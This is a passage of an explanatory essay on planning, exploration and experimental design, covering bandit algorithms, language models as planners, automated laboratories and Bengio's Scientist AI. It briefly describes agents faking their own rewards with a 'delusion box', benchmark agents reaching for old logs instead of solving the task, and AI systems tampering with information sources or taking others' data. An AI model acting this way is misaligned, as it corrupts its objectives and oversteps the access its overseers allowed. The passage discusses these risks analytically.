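Monte Carlo tree search, the method in Veness and colleagues' approximation of AIXI, is a practical descendant of sparse sampling. It doesn't sample every action equally. In the version that Levente Kocsis and Csaba Szepesvári published in 2006, the program picks the action with the highest value of

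average reward so far + c · √(ln N / n)

where N is the number of visits to the state, n is the number of times it has tried the action there, and c is a constant. The second term is large for actions that the program has neglected, so it occasionally returns to them.

### No free lunch

The results so far concern how much computation it takes to plan from a known model. The no-free-lunch theorem, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997, concerns search when the problem is unknown. It measures effort only by the number of places a method has to look. All methods that never look in the same place twice perform equally well when their performance is averaged uniformly over all possible problems on a finite set.

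Suppose each of three boxes may or may not contain a prize, giving eight possible arrangements. Opening any two boxes will reveal at least one prize in six of the eight. Now suppose that whenever a box contains a prize, so do all the boxes to its right. Only four arrangements remain. Opening the rightmost box first finds a prize immediately in three of them, while opening the leftmost first does so in only one.

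The uniform average is a very strong assumption. It makes every unopened box independent of the opened ones, so a planner can learn nothing from experience. Almost all the problems in such an average lack any pattern that would allow a short description. AIXI's prior is very different because it favours short programs. The theorem therefore rules out a planner that needs no assumptions, but it allows one that does well in any world with simple regularities.

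### How much the worst case matters

One conclusion from these results is that general knowledge of planning is useless without structure that only domain knowledge can supply. Bylander called his results "not encouraging for domain-independent planning". He expected the subject to become the study of many special-purpose problems, each with its own techniques.

The other view is that worst cases are rare and good approximations are usually enough. Bylander himself mentioned evidence that most planning problems are easy under certain assumptions about how they arise. *AI and Intro Theory* (2025), also on *Computational Complexity*, points out that existing tools can solve or closely approximate many practical cases of NP-complete problems, such as planning a salesman's route. But OpenAI's recent proof of the unique games conjecture implies, as Aaronson explains, that for many optimisation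 problems it is NP-hard to do even slightly better than one of the main approximation methods.

Chess and Go are good tests of whether computational hardness rules out strong play. Both are EXPTIME-complete when generalized to boards of any size (for Go, under Japanese rules). That result doesn't apply to the ordinary boards, but chess still has about 10^44 possible positions and Go about 10^170, far too many to list. Computers nevertheless play both games much better than any human.

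DeepMind's AlphaZero, from 2017, did this with tree search and a neural network. The network narrows the tree by picking out promising moves, and it estimates who is winning so that the search can stop after a few moves. In the Go program AlphaGo Zero, the network alone had an Elo rating of about 3,055, compared with 5,185 when it also used search. A 400-point difference means the stronger player should win about ten games out of eleven.

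This is only partly a success for general planning, because what each network learned was specific to one game, and DeepMind had to train a separate network for each. But the same algorithm produced that knowledge from the rules, without human experts, by playing millions of games against itself. This was possible because the rules of a board game are a perfect simulator.

Hard cases may also come up rarely until someone searches for them. In 2022, Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program to exploit weaknesses in KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. Human amateurs could beat their program, but it won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings.

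### Language models as planners

Large language models have become much better at planning. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) gave several models 360 new tasks from eight domains, including stacking blocks, delivering packages and the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. Each task came with a complete description in PDDL, a standard planning language based on STRIPS. The models could not use tools, and a separate program checked every plan. For comparison, the researchers ran conventional planners, including LAMA and Scorpion Maidu, with a limit of 30 minutes per task. They then repeated the test with all meaningful names replaced by random strings.

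| System | Tasks solved, ordinary names | Tasks solved, scrambled names |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu (planner) | 234 | 234 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| LAMA (planner) | 204 | 204 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |

Scrambling the names removes hints about the domain without changing the problem. Every model that had solved any tasks did worse without these hints, but the strongest lost only 14 tasks. Gemini 3.1 Pro often recognised four of the domains from their structure, so it may have been remembering similar puzzles in those. It never recognised the other four but lost only seven tasks in them, which suggests that much of its planning skill is general. Corrêa and colleagues think GPT-5's big improvement over GPT-4.1 probably came from training on problems that require reasoning.

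No system was best in every domain. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 44 of the 45 sandwich-making tasks and Scorpion Maidu solved 23, but on the 45 planetary rover tasks Gemini solved 16 and Scorpion Maidu solved 31. The language models also used far more computing power, while the conventional planners solved many tasks within seconds on a single processor core. The test accepted any valid plan, but conventional planners are still much better at finding the shortest one.

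The conventional planners are good evidence that planning can be general. Their only information about sandwiches or rovers is the PDDL description, and they find useful structure in it automatically. LAMA, for example, estimates the distance to the goal partly by assuming that actions never make anything false. Bylander had shown that this simplified problem is in P, as long as no action requires something to be false. So a planner can exploit structure without knowing anything about the domain beyond a correct description of it, at least in many ordinary problems.

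Language models can help write that description. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) tested a system in which a language model translates a task into PDDL and passes it to a conventional planner. On PlanBench, an easier set of planning tasks, this raised the small model GPT-5-mini's average score from 77% to 92%. With GPT-5.4, the system solved every task in three of the four groups and did much better than GPT-5.4 alone. Gemini 3 Flash already solved about 97% by itself and gained almost nothing. The language model supplies knowledge of the task and the planner does the searching, so a model with little planning skill can still produce good plans.

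## Exploration: how to act when the environment is unknown

A conventional planner can work in many domains, but only after somebody has described what each action does. When nobody knows this, the decision-maker has to find out by trying actions, and it loses reward while it learns. The theory of exploration is about how to keep that loss small. It assumes less about the environment than any other part of sequential decision theory except AIXI, so it is the best candidate for know-how that works anywhere.

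### Bandits and regret

The simplest exploration problem is the multi-armed bandit, named after slot machines. A gambler faces a row of machines, or "arms", with different average payouts. In each round the gambler pulls one arm and sees its payout, which varies randomly around that arm's average. Pulling an arm doesn't change the machines, so a bandit is an MDP with only one state.

Regret is the reward that the gambler loses by not knowing the best arm from the start. After T rounds it is

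T · r* − [ r(a₁) + … + r(a_T) ]

where r* is the average payout of the best arm and r(aₜ) is the average payout of the arm that the gambler pulls in round t. If the best arm pays 0.6 on average and another pays 0.5, each pull of the other arm adds 0.1 to the regret.

Some regret is unavoidable because similar arms are hard to tell apart. If payouts have a standard deviation of 1, it takes on the order of 100 pulls to detect a difference of 0.1, and 10,000 to detect a difference of 0.01. In 1985, Tze Leung Lai and Herbert Robbins proved that regret must grow at least in proportion to ln T for any rule that does well on all bandits of a given kind. This condition excludes rules such as always pulling the second arm, which has no regret if that arm is best but regret proportional to T otherwise. For two arms that differ by 0.1, the long-run minimum is about 20 × ln T. That comes to about 276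 after a million rounds, compared with 100,000 for always pulling the worse arm. Each tenfold increase in T adds about 46 to the minimum.

### Optimism and Thompson sampling

The best-known rule for bandits is UCB, short for "upper confidence bound". In a version that Peter Auer and colleagues published in 2002, the gambler pulls the arm with the highest value of

average payout so far + √(2 ln t / n)

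where t is the number of the round and n is the number of times the gambler has pulled that arm. Monte Carlo tree search uses the same formula to choose which moves to examine.

Suppose at round 100 one arm has an average of 0.6 from 80 pulls, and another has an average of 0.5 from 20 pulls. The first scores 0.6 + 0.34 = 0.94 and the second scores 0.5 + 0.68 = 1.18, so the gambler pulls the second. If its average stays at 0.5, the gambler will pull it 29 times in a row before its score falls below the first arm's.

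This is called optimism in the face of uncertainty. The gambler treats each arm as if it were about as good as the evidence allows. If the arm really is that good, the gambler profits, and if it isn't, the gambler soon learns this from the extra pulls. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) proves two bounds for a close variant of the rule. When the gaps between the arms are fixed, regret grows logarithmically with T, the slowest growth that Lai and Robbins's result allows. In the worst case over all gaps, regret grows roughly as √(AT), where A is the number of arms, and no other rule can do much better.

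Thompson sampling, which William Thompson proposed in 1933, explores through randomness instead of a bonus. The gambler keeps a probability distribution for each arm's average payout, draws one value at random from each distribution, and pulls the arm with the highest draw. In the example above, if payouts have a standard deviation of 1 and the gambler started with no opinion about the arms, the second arm gets the higher draw about 34% of the time. As evidence accumulates, the distributions narrow and the gambler tries inferior arms less often.

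*Thompson Sampling Is 2-Competitive for Mistakes* (Sellke and Valiant, 2026) proves that Thompson sampling makes at most twice as many mistakes on average as any other policy, where a mistake is a pull of any arm except the best. An early version of GPT-5.6 found the proof, which confirms a conjecture from 2014. The proof compares the Bellman equations for Thompson sampling and for the best policy, one round at a time. The result assumes that the gambler's initial probabilities are right, that the arms are independent, and that an arm changes only when the gambler pulls it.

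A single round shows why the factor can't be smaller than 2. If one of two arms has a 99% chance of being best, pulling it is a mistake 1% of the time. Thompson sampling pulls that arm 99% of the time and the other arm 1% of the time, so it is wrong 1.98% of the time. But the theorem counts all mistakes equally, whether they lose a lot of reward or almost none.

### From bandits to MDPs

In an MDP, an action also affects which states the learner can reach next, so the learner may have to plan several steps to reach something it hasn't tried. UCB-VI, an algorithm described by Chen and colleagues, handles this by adding optimism to the Bellman equation. The learner acts for K episodes of H steps each, and the environment restarts after each one. It estimates the transition probabilities from how often each action has led to each next state. It then calculates the value of each state, working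 backwards from the last step and adding a bonus to the reward for each action. In the simplest version, the bonus is proportional to H/√N, where N is the number of times the learner has tried that action in that state at that step. The backward calculation includes these bonuses in the values of earlier states, so the learner moves towards states and actions it has rarely tried.

Posterior sampling similarly extends Thompson's idea to MDPs. The learner draws a complete MDP at random from its posterior distribution, works out the best policy for it, and follows that policy for a whole episode.

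Once K is large enough, the regret of UCB-VI grows roughly as

√(S · A · H³ · K)

where S is the number of states and A the number of actions. Chen and colleagues also prove that no learner can do better than this in the worst case, apart from constants and logarithmic factors. Their proof uses an MDP with two states, one that pays 1 per step and one that pays nothing for the rest of the episode. Every action in the good state has a chance of about 1/H of ending in the bad one, but at each step one action is very slightly safer than the others. Any learner needs many attempts to identify it. Putting many copies of this problem together gives the bound for larger numbers of states.

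More surprisingly, exploring requires hardly any extra samples. Chen and colleagues point out that, for high enough precision, UCB-VI needs about as many samples as a learner that has an ideal simulator and can start it in any state.

The number of samples can still be enormous. The laboratory with ten instruments and one technician has 1,024 states and 11 actions (recalibrate one of the instruments, or none). If an episode lasts 20 steps and the reward per step is at most 1, getting within 1 of the best total reward takes on the order of 90 million episodes, ignoring constants and logarithms. The guarantee for UCB-VI applies only after about 10^14 episodes, although a newer algorithm called MVP avoids this delay. With 100 instruments, the estimate of 90 million episodes rises to about 10^36.

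These figures are for a learner that assumes nothing about how the states are related. A learner that knows the instruments drift independently has only ten drift rates to estimate, and a few hundred runs of each instrument would be enough to estimate them fairly well.

### A lock with 20 steps

Suppose a lock has two buttons and opens after the right sequence of 20 presses. One wrong press spoils the attempt, and the learner has to start again. This is equivalent to the 20-bit code that AIXI had to guess, so pressing buttons at random takes about a million attempts on average. Now suppose the lock clicks at certain points if every press so far has been right. A systematic learner can then work on one part of the sequence at a time.

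| When the lock clicks | Most attempts a systematic learner needs |
|---|---|
| after every press | 21 |
| after every fifth press | 125 |
| after every tenth press | 2,047 |
| never, it only opens at the end | 1,048,576 |

The first row assumes the learner knows it is facing a lock. An optimistic learner without this knowledge would also test what the buttons do after a wrong press, in case something good happens there. It would fail at most 78 times, because there are 78 combinations of step, state and button, and each failed attempt tests at least one new combination. Knowing how to explore in general therefore reduces a million attempts to fewer than 80, and knowing about locks reduces that to 21.

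In a similar test called DeepSea, an agent starts at the top left of an N × N grid, moves down one row at each step, and has to go right every time to reach the goal. *Deep Exploration via Randomized Value Functions* (2017) reports that methods that add random actions need a number of episodes that grows exponentially with N, although the grid has only N² squares. Its own method avoids this exponential growth by adding random variation to the estimated values of the actions instead. *Randomized Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with General Value Function Approximation* (2021) found that another method of this kind did about as well as UCB-style bonuses on a 10 × 10 grid.

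All these methods depend on recognising the intermediate states. *When Is Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning Not Scary?* (Liu, Chung and colleagues, 2022) describes a version of the silent lock as a POMDP with two hidden states at each step, "good" and "bad", which look identical until the end. The number of attempts needed then grows exponentially with the length of the sequence, whichever algorithm the learner uses. For the 20-step lock, trying each sequence once in order takes about 524,000 attempts on average, about half as many as guessing at random.

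Noisy observations can be enough for efficient learning in a POMDP. Liu and colleagues call a POMDP "weakly revealing" if its observations contain at least some information that distinguishes the hidden states, and they prove that an optimistic learner then needs only a polynomial number of samples. The learner keeps every model that fits its observations almost as well as the best one does, finds the policy that earns the most reward under any of these models, and follows it. The number of samples rises as the observations become less informative. If the learner needs m observations in a row to distinguish the states, the number grows exponentially with m, and Liu and colleagues show that no algorithm can avoid this. Their algorithm also takes an impractical amount of computation, since even planning in a known POMDP is very hard.

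### Rewarding curiosity

The bonus in UCB-VI is an intrinsic reward, meaning a reward for exploring rather than for achieving an external goal. It depends on how often the learner has visited each state, which works poorly in large environments because the same state rarely occurs twice. Designers have therefore tried rewarding outcomes that the learner failed to predict, but a learner can then keep earning reward by observing random noise, which it can never learn to predict.

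After pressing the green button once, the agent from the discussion of AIXI gives program B a probability of 80% and program C 20%. Pressing the red button would reveal which program is right. Suppose there is also a yellow button that shows the result of a coin toss. The result of yellow has an entropy (a measure of unpredictability) of 1 bit, while that of red has only 0.72 bits, so an agent that seeks unpredictable outcomes will press yellow forever. An agent that seeks information gain, the expected reduction in its uncertainty about which program is right, will press red, because the coin toss gives no information about the programs.

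*Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* (Orseau, 2011) proposed an agent whose only goal is to explore its world as well as possible, without rewards or a teacher. It worked only in deterministic environments. Orseau said in a Machine Intelligence Research Institute interview, *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence* (2013), that it might "stare at a detuned TV screen forever". *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments* (Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter, 2013) solved this problem with an agent that maximises information gain across all computable environments, including random ones. This agent provably learns to predict the results even of actions it does not take, whereas the guarantee for AIXI covers only the actions it takes.

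A knowledge-seeking agent has no conflict between exploring and using what it knows, because exploring is its goal. It also has less reason to deceive itself. Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, considered agents with a "delusion box" that lets them change their own observations. A reward-seeking agent can use the box to show itself high rewards, but a knowledge-seeking agent learns nothing from observations it has made up.

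Orseau and colleagues also showed that their agent avoids traps it can never leave, since it would have little left to learn there. This protects only the agent's own ability to learn. Its objective doesn't discourage it from causing an explosion that would answer an open question and leave the agent intact.

### When mistakes are permanent

The gambler can always pull another arm and the lock can always start again, so no mistake in either problem is permanent. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) argue in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* that nearly all of learning theory relies on some assumption like this, such as that the environment restarts regularly or that the learner can get from any state to any other. A less obvious way to ignore permanent mistakes is to compare the learner only with the best it could do from its present position. *A Strongly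 Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) points out that an agent that destroys itself at the first step is optimal by this standard, because nothing it could do afterwards would make any difference.

Under these assumptions the usual advice is to try everything often enough. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* proves that an agent guaranteed to become optimal in every computable environment must do this even when it is dangerous. Suppose the agent stops trying some course of action after n attempts. There is a computable environment that matches everything the agent has seen so far but gives it maximum reward forever after attempt n + 1. An agent that never makes that attempt is not optimal there, so it must keep trying. If each attempt carries a 1% risk of destruction, the agent has only about a 5% chance of surviving 300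 of them. The theorem assumes that the real environment offers no way to get nearly maximum reward forever, and it allows for the possibility that the agent instead loses the ability to do the dangerous thing at all.

An alternative to experimenting is to learn from existing records. Chen and colleagues describe methods for this that subtract the UCB bonus instead of adding it, so that uncertainty counts against an action. The two arms from the earlier example then score 0.26 and −0.18, and the gambler stays with the first, whereas adding the bonus favored the second on the same evidence. The theory is not enough to choose between the two formulas unless someone knows whether a mistake would be recoverable.

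Records also have to cover the actions a good policy would take. They can mislead, too. If doctors gave a drug mainly to patients who looked strong, and nobody recorded how strong the patients looked, the drug will seem better than it is. Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee (2026), in *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning*, argue that more data and computation are not enough to solve every decision problem, and that a learner also needs knowledge of the causes at work.

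Another option is to ask for help. Plaut and colleagues model a learner that can ask a mentor what to do whenever its situation is unlike any it has seen before. They prove that its average performance approaches the mentor's while its requests become rarer, even if some mistakes are permanent and no state ever repeats. The method needs a measure of how similar two situations are, and it assumes that similar situations call for similar actions. It can also be very slow. If ten numbers describe a situation, halving their bound on average regret takes about four million times as many steps.

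*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* proposes an agent called Mentee, which also lets a mentor explore for it, and does so more often when the expected information gain is high. Mentee eventually performs at least as well as the mentor. In both cases, the learner's safety depends on what the mentor already knows.

### Know-how and limits

The rules for exploring are some of the most general know-how in sequential decision theory. UCB is a one-line formula that applies equally to choosing catalysts, advertisements and moves in Go. Its principle of favouring options with uncertain value over random ones is useful almost anywhere that mistakes do little harm. A better method accounts for the entire difference between 78 failures and a million attempts at the same lock.

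Much of the rest of the theory sets limits that apply to every learner. Knowing the proof of the √(SAH³K) bound doesn't reduce the number of samples a system needs in the worst case. At most, it might keep the system from attempting something the bound rules out.

Exploration matters for a science system partly because the system could use it to learn a world model it lacks. The theory suggests that this is easiest when little is lost on each attempt, attempts can be repeated, and feedback comes early. Simulations and automated laboratories often meet these conditions, but so do some harmful activities. A fraudster with thousands of stolen accounts can treat the loss of one as the end of an episode and start again with the next. There is no such chance to learn when a plan has to work the first time. So how much a system can learn by exploring probably depends more on how many attempts people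 let it make and what feedback it gets than on whether it has studied the theory.

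## Choosing the next experiment

Scientists have to decide what to measure next when time, money and samples are short. They often want the knowledge itself, whereas a gambler explores in order to earn more later. Choosing what to measure is a planning problem, so a system that does science would face it even if it never did anything outside a laboratory.

### Measuring information

Lindley (1956), in *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment*, proposed a way to compare experiments whose purpose is "not to reach decisions but rather to gain knowledge about the world". Let θ stand for whatever the scientist wants to know, ξ for the design of the experiment, and y for its result. In the notation of Rainforth, Foster and colleagues (2023), in *Modern Bayesian Experimental Design*, the expected information gain is

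EIG(ξ) = H[p(θ)] − average over y of H[p(θ | y, ξ)]

H is the entropy, which for a set of probabilities p is −Σ p · log₂ p, measured in bits. The first term is the uncertainty about θ before the experiment, and the second is the uncertainty that will remain afterwards, on average. The same quantity can be written as

EIG(ξ) = average over θ and y of log₂ [ p(y | θ, ξ) / p(y | ξ) ]

Here p(y | θ, ξ) is the probability of a result if θ is true, and p(y | ξ) is its probability given only what the scientist knows now. So a good experiment has a result that is hard to predict now but would be easy to predict for someone who knew θ, unlike a coin toss, which would still be hard to predict.

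Suppose a chemical reaction happens only at or above a certain temperature setting, which is equally likely to be any of 16. The chemist's uncertainty about that setting is log₂ 16 = 4 bits.

| Setting tested | Chance of a reaction | Expected information gain |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1/2 | 1.00 bits |
| 4 | 1/4 | 0.81 bits |
| 2 | 1/8 | 0.54 bits |
| 1 | 1/16 | 0.34 bits |

Testing the middle setting halves the number of possibilities whatever the result, so four tests always find the threshold. No method can guarantee finding it in three, because a yes-or-no test can't give more than 1 bit on average. Starting at setting 1 and working upwards takes 8.4 tests on average and sometimes 15. If the test gives the wrong result 10% of the time, testing the middle setting gives only 0.53 bits on average, and the chemist needs at least about twice as many tests.

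These figures are reliable only if the chemist's model is accurate. Suppose the reaction happens only between settings 3 and 6. The chemist tests settings 8, 12, 14 and 15, sees nothing each time, and concludes with complete certainty that the threshold is 16. Rainforth and colleagues say this dependence is arguably unavoidable, because the scientist is reasoning about data that don't exist yet. They think rules of thumb may work better when nobody can build an accurate model.

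The calculation can also require a lot of computation. With a realistic model, a computer has to simulate many results and, for each one, average over many values of θ to find how surprising that result is. Reducing the mean squared error by a factor of 100 takes about 1,000 times as much computation with the basic method, compared with 100 times for an ordinary average. Rainforth and colleagues describe newer methods that have removed much of this difficulty.

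### One step ahead or a whole series

The usual procedure is to run the experiment with the highest expected information gain, update the probabilities by Bayes' rule, and repeat. This looks only one step ahead. It is the best possible procedure for finding the threshold, but it can fail badly on other problems.

Suppose a chemist has two samples, each equally likely to be compound X or compound Y, and wants to know only whether they are the same. The chemist has time for two tests. Identifying one sample gives no information about whether they match, because the other could still be either compound. A side-by-side comparison is right 70% of the time, which gives 0.12 bits of information. A chemist who looks only one step ahead will therefore choose the comparison twice, for a total of 0.22 bits if the errors are independent, even though identifying both samples would give the full 1 bit.

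Planning the whole series of experiments uses the Bellman equation again, with bits of information in place of reward. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) describes automated laboratories as a natural case of a POMDP. The hidden state is the truth about what the laboratory is studying, and the belief state is the current probability of each theory. With 40 possible experiments that each have two outcomes, looking one step ahead means checking 80 cases, and looking ten steps ahead means checking about 10^19.

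Deep Adaptive Design, which Adam Foster and colleagues published in 2021, does most of the computation for choosing experiments before the first one begins. It trains a neural network on simulated series of experiments to maximise the total information gained from a series. The network can then choose each real experiment almost instantly.

Choosing an experiment by looking one step ahead requires only probability theory, so a science system could do it without training in dynamic programming. It would do somewhat worse on problems like the one with the two samples, unless someone treated the two identifications as a single experiment.

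### Optimising, labelling and stopping

Researchers often want to find the best catalyst or alloy rather than understand all of them. In Bayesian optimisation, a statistical model predicts the result of each untried option and estimates how uncertain that prediction is. Researchers then test the option that scores highest on a formula, commonly the expected improvement over the best result so far.

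Suppose the hardest alloy so far scores 72. The model predicts 70 for one new alloy, with a standard deviation of 2, and 60 for another, with a standard deviation of 15. The expected improvement is 0.17 for the first and 1.8 for the second. The second is therefore the better one to test, although it will probably be softer than the first. Like UCB, expected improvement favors uncertain options.

Active learning is a way of choosing which examples to label when labelling is slow or expensive. A chemist who wants to predict the solubility of a million molecules may be able to measure only a few hundred, so it makes sense to measure those that would most improve the predictions for the rest. Rainforth and colleagues treat Bayesian optimisation and active learning as special cases of adaptive experimental design.

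A scientist also has to decide when to stop experimenting. Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test, developed during the Second World War, compares two hypotheses after every result. Suppose a catalyst works in either 80% or 20% of runs, and the two are equally likely at first. Each success multiplies the odds of the 80% hypothesis by 4, and each failure divides them by 4. To keep the error rate to at most about 5%, the scientist stops when the odds pass 19 to 1 in either direction, which happens here when successes and failures differ by three. The test takes 4.8 runs on average and is wrong 1.5% of the time, while a fixed series of nine runs, decided by majority, is wrong 2.0% of the time.

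### From robot scientists to A-Lab

Automated laboratories use these methods. According to *Embodied Science Agents* (2026), chemists were already using closed-loop systems to optimise reaction conditions in the 1970s and 1980s. In 2004, Ross King and colleagues described a "robot scientist" that investigated the functions of yeast genes. It chose experiments to distinguish between competing hypotheses at low expected cost. This strategy cost about a third as much as always running the cheapest experiment, and about a hundredth as much as choosing at random.

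*An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) describes A-Lab, which makes inorganic powders at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. A model trained on published papers proposes up to five recipes for a target compound, by analogy with similar compounds. Robots mix the ingredients, heat them in a furnace and measure the product by X-ray diffraction. Other models identify what the product contains from the X-ray pattern. If no recipe gives a yield above 50%, an active-learning algorithm proposes new ones.

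In 17 days, A-Lab tried 353 recipes and made 36 of its 57 targets, by the paper's corrected count. Thirty of these came from recipes based on the literature. Active learning improved the yield for nine targets, including six for which the first recipes had produced nothing. A-Lab used it only on the harder targets, so this comparison understates its value. But it also relied on chemical knowledge, in particular that solids tend to react two at a time and that some intermediate products leave too little energy to form the target. By recording which pairs had reacted, it could rule out up to 80% of the possible recipes for some targets.

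A-Lab's original paper reported 41 successes out of 58 and described the compounds as novel. Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024) examined these and two more that A-Lab's team had made with human help, and concluded in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* that none were new. About two thirds of the claimed successes were probably known compounds in which different elements share crystal positions at random, whereas the predictions had assumed that each element had its own positions. Leeman and colleagues also judged automated analysis of X-ray patterns unreliable.

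The A-Lab team, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, responded with an *Author Correction*. They had checked the patterns by hand and confirmed 36 of 40 successes, with the other four inconclusive. They removed one compound that had been in the training data by mistake. They also said that "new" had meant new to the prediction platform, not necessarily new to science. The corrected paper counts partly disordered versions of a target as successes, so it doesn't really refute Leeman and colleagues on novelty.

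The dispute also shows a limit of choosing experiments by formula. If the ordered and disordered versions of a compound produce nearly the same X-ray pattern, another X-ray measurement gives almost no information about which one is in the crucible. An algorithm can account for this only if its list of theories includes the disordered version.

### Laboratories in 2025 and 2026

Newer systems cover more kinds of work. *The convergent laboratory* (2026) describes a group with seven automated laboratories, one of which tested 30 catalysts in two hours. The group's scientists could add their own chemical knowledge by directly editing what the machine-learning model had inferred. In September 2026, Chalmers University of Technology announced in *Från hypotes och experiment till nya upptäckter* that the robot scientist Eve, originally built for drug development, now uses language models and automated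 reasoning. Eve identifies open questions about yeast, proposes experiments and evaluates the results.

Sometimes a laboratory can run every experiment instead of choosing among them. *The Precursor Genome* presents 1,035 reactions that A-Lab ran between pairs of 46 ingredients. There are exactly 1,035 possible pairs, so A-Lab apparently tried them all.

A Google project shows why an automated laboratory needs good controls. Zhang (2026) reports in *AI智能体自主完成湿实验室闭环测试* that Google's AI agents designed molecules, tested them with a liquid-handling robot and revised their designs. In a screen involving the protein myoglobin, the system identified a molecule as better, but a control experiment showed that the molecule did not recognise its target. The system then changed its design rules and did better in the next round. People still review the molecules and plans, and supervise the robot.

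The British research funding agency ARIA built a test of experimental skill that models can't pass from memory. Rowstron and Chadha (2026), in *An AI Scientist Benchmark*, created five virtual worlds, each with about five hidden rules that differ from those on Earth. In a system called Albert, language models in separate roles proposed hypotheses and experiments, chose what to test, and ran the test with simulated instruments. Each attempt lasted up to 24 hours, and only the best of three counted.

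GPT-5.5 found all five rules in the chemistry world, while Gemini 3.5 Flash found two. Gemini found every rule in the cause-and-effect world, where GPT-5.5 missed one. In physics, ecology and genetics, neither model found more than three of the five. Scores had already risen sharply over the preceding six months, and newer models have since replaced both.

In a second test, the models had to find a good alloy by adjusting 40 ingredients, with noisy measurements and a charge for every experiment after the first 15. In versions of Albert that could write their own code, Gemini 3.1 often built elaborate optimisers, including Bayesian ones, and found the best materials on average. But it used about 159 experiments per run, compared with 35 for GPT-5.4, and its programs often ran out of time or memory. GPT-5.4 mostly tested small variations on its best result so far. Access to code and to lessons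 from earlier runs brought surprisingly little automatic benefit. The models clearly knew optimisation theory, and their runs went well or badly depending on whether the method suited the budget.

### The bottleneck moves to testing

Choosing experiments well matters more when ideas are plentiful and few experiments can be run. In *AI in Science*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) found that as AI makes some stages of research easier, the bottleneck moves to physical experiments and validation. Their evidence includes a survey of 637 scientists, in which about 44% said their main bottleneck had moved to later stages of research over the past two years, and 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown (Hall, *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*). The scientists came from online panels, which may have attracted frequent users of AI.

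If a laboratory can test only 20 of its 1,000 hypotheses, choosing those 20 better could be more useful than generating another 1,000. This is an argument for including experimental design in a science system. But better choices can't make cells grow faster, and the biomedical data scientist James Zou told Hall that laboratories can still automate only a few kinds of experiment, mostly in chemistry.

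### An experiment generator without an agent

Bengio and colleagues argue that an AI system can design experiments without being an agent. Their Scientist AI assigns a probability to each theory that could explain the data. A separate neural network, the experiment generator, proposes experiments that would help decide between the theories. People carry out or simulate the experiments, add the results to the data, and repeat the cycle.

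There are far too many possible experiments to score one by one, so the generator has to learn where the good ones are. Bengio and colleagues would first train another network to estimate information gain, using made-up examples:

1. The current generator proposes an experiment, with some extra randomness for variety.
2. The Scientist AI draws a relevant theory at random, according to its current probabilities.
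3. Assuming that this theory is true, the Scientist AI draws a possible result of the experiment.
4. The Scientist AI calculates log₂ [ p(y | θ, ξ) / p(y | ξ) ] for that result, and the estimator learns to predict this number from the description of the experiment alone.

In the temperature example, suppose the generator proposes setting 1. In 15 cases out of 16, the threshold under the theory is higher, so the result is "no reaction". This result has a probability of 1 under the theory and 15/16 overall, which gives 0.09 bits. In the remaining case, the result is a reaction, which gives 4 bits. The estimator can't predict which result will occur, so it learns the average, 0.34 bits. Setting 8 always gives 1 bit.

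The estimator's output then serves as the training signal for the generator. The method, called GFlowNet, teaches a network to produce each option with a probability that rises with its score, instead of always producing the best one. If the probability were proportional to the score, the generator would propose setting 8 about three times as often as setting 1. This gives people a varied list to choose from, which is useful if the estimator is sometimes wrong.

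This scheme uses the mathematics of information gain but does very little planning. The generator scores each experiment by what it would reveal on its own, so it would make the one-step mistake with the two samples unless the list of experiments included "identify both". Bengio and colleagues present the scheme as evidence that research may not need agents. The evidence seems fairly good for choosing single experiments, and weaker for projects whose early steps become useful only later.

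A more recent plan from LawZero, the non-profit that Bengio founded, goes further. In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026) describe a system that performs no experiments and has no goal of understanding more than it can deduce from past data. If two theories fit the data equally well, it averages over them. It has "no drive to resolve uncertainty through intervention in the world", and users have no way to give it one. It would go on giving each of the 16 temperature settings a probability of 1/16 forever.

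People could still use such a system to choose experiments. They could ask it how likely a reaction is at setting 8, both overall and under each theory, and calculate the information gain themselves. This is practical for 16 settings, but for millions of possible molecules they would need a program to search the options, and that program would do much the same job as the experiment generator. So the two plans differ mainly in whether the search for informative experiments happens inside or outside the AI system.

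### Whether seeking information is safer than seeking reward

When the question is narrow, an information objective has the advantage of an upper limit. There are only 4 bits to learn about the temperature threshold, so once the system has found it, further experiments add nothing to the objective. A reward such as profit has no such limit. The advantage mostly disappears for agents like Orseau's, which seek knowledge about the whole world and would always find more to learn.

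But the formula for information gain doesn't account for harm. Suppose the 16 settings are doses of a drug, and the threshold is the lowest dose that poisons people. The most informative test is to give someone dose 8, which has a 50% chance of poisoning them, possibly severely. Doctors instead start with the lowest dose and work upwards. They get only 0.34 bits from the first test, but they can stop at the first sign of poisoning. Bengio and colleagues would therefore also use the Scientist AI as a guardrail, to estimate the risk of each proposed experiment and block the dangerous ones.

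They also warn that an AI system that designs real experiments might tamper with the sources of its information gain. It should gain little from faking data, for the same reason that Orseau's knowledge-seeking agents have no use for a delusion box. But it might take someone else's genuine data, which may answer its question faster than any experiment. In ARIA's benchmark, some agents similarly tried to read old logs that were within reach instead of rediscovering the rules. Rowstron and Chadha did not consider this irrational, because the logs were useful evidence, but they had to isolate the runs from one another. Because the experiment generator learns from an estimate of information gain, it will also learn to propose more of any type of experiment that the estimator overrates.

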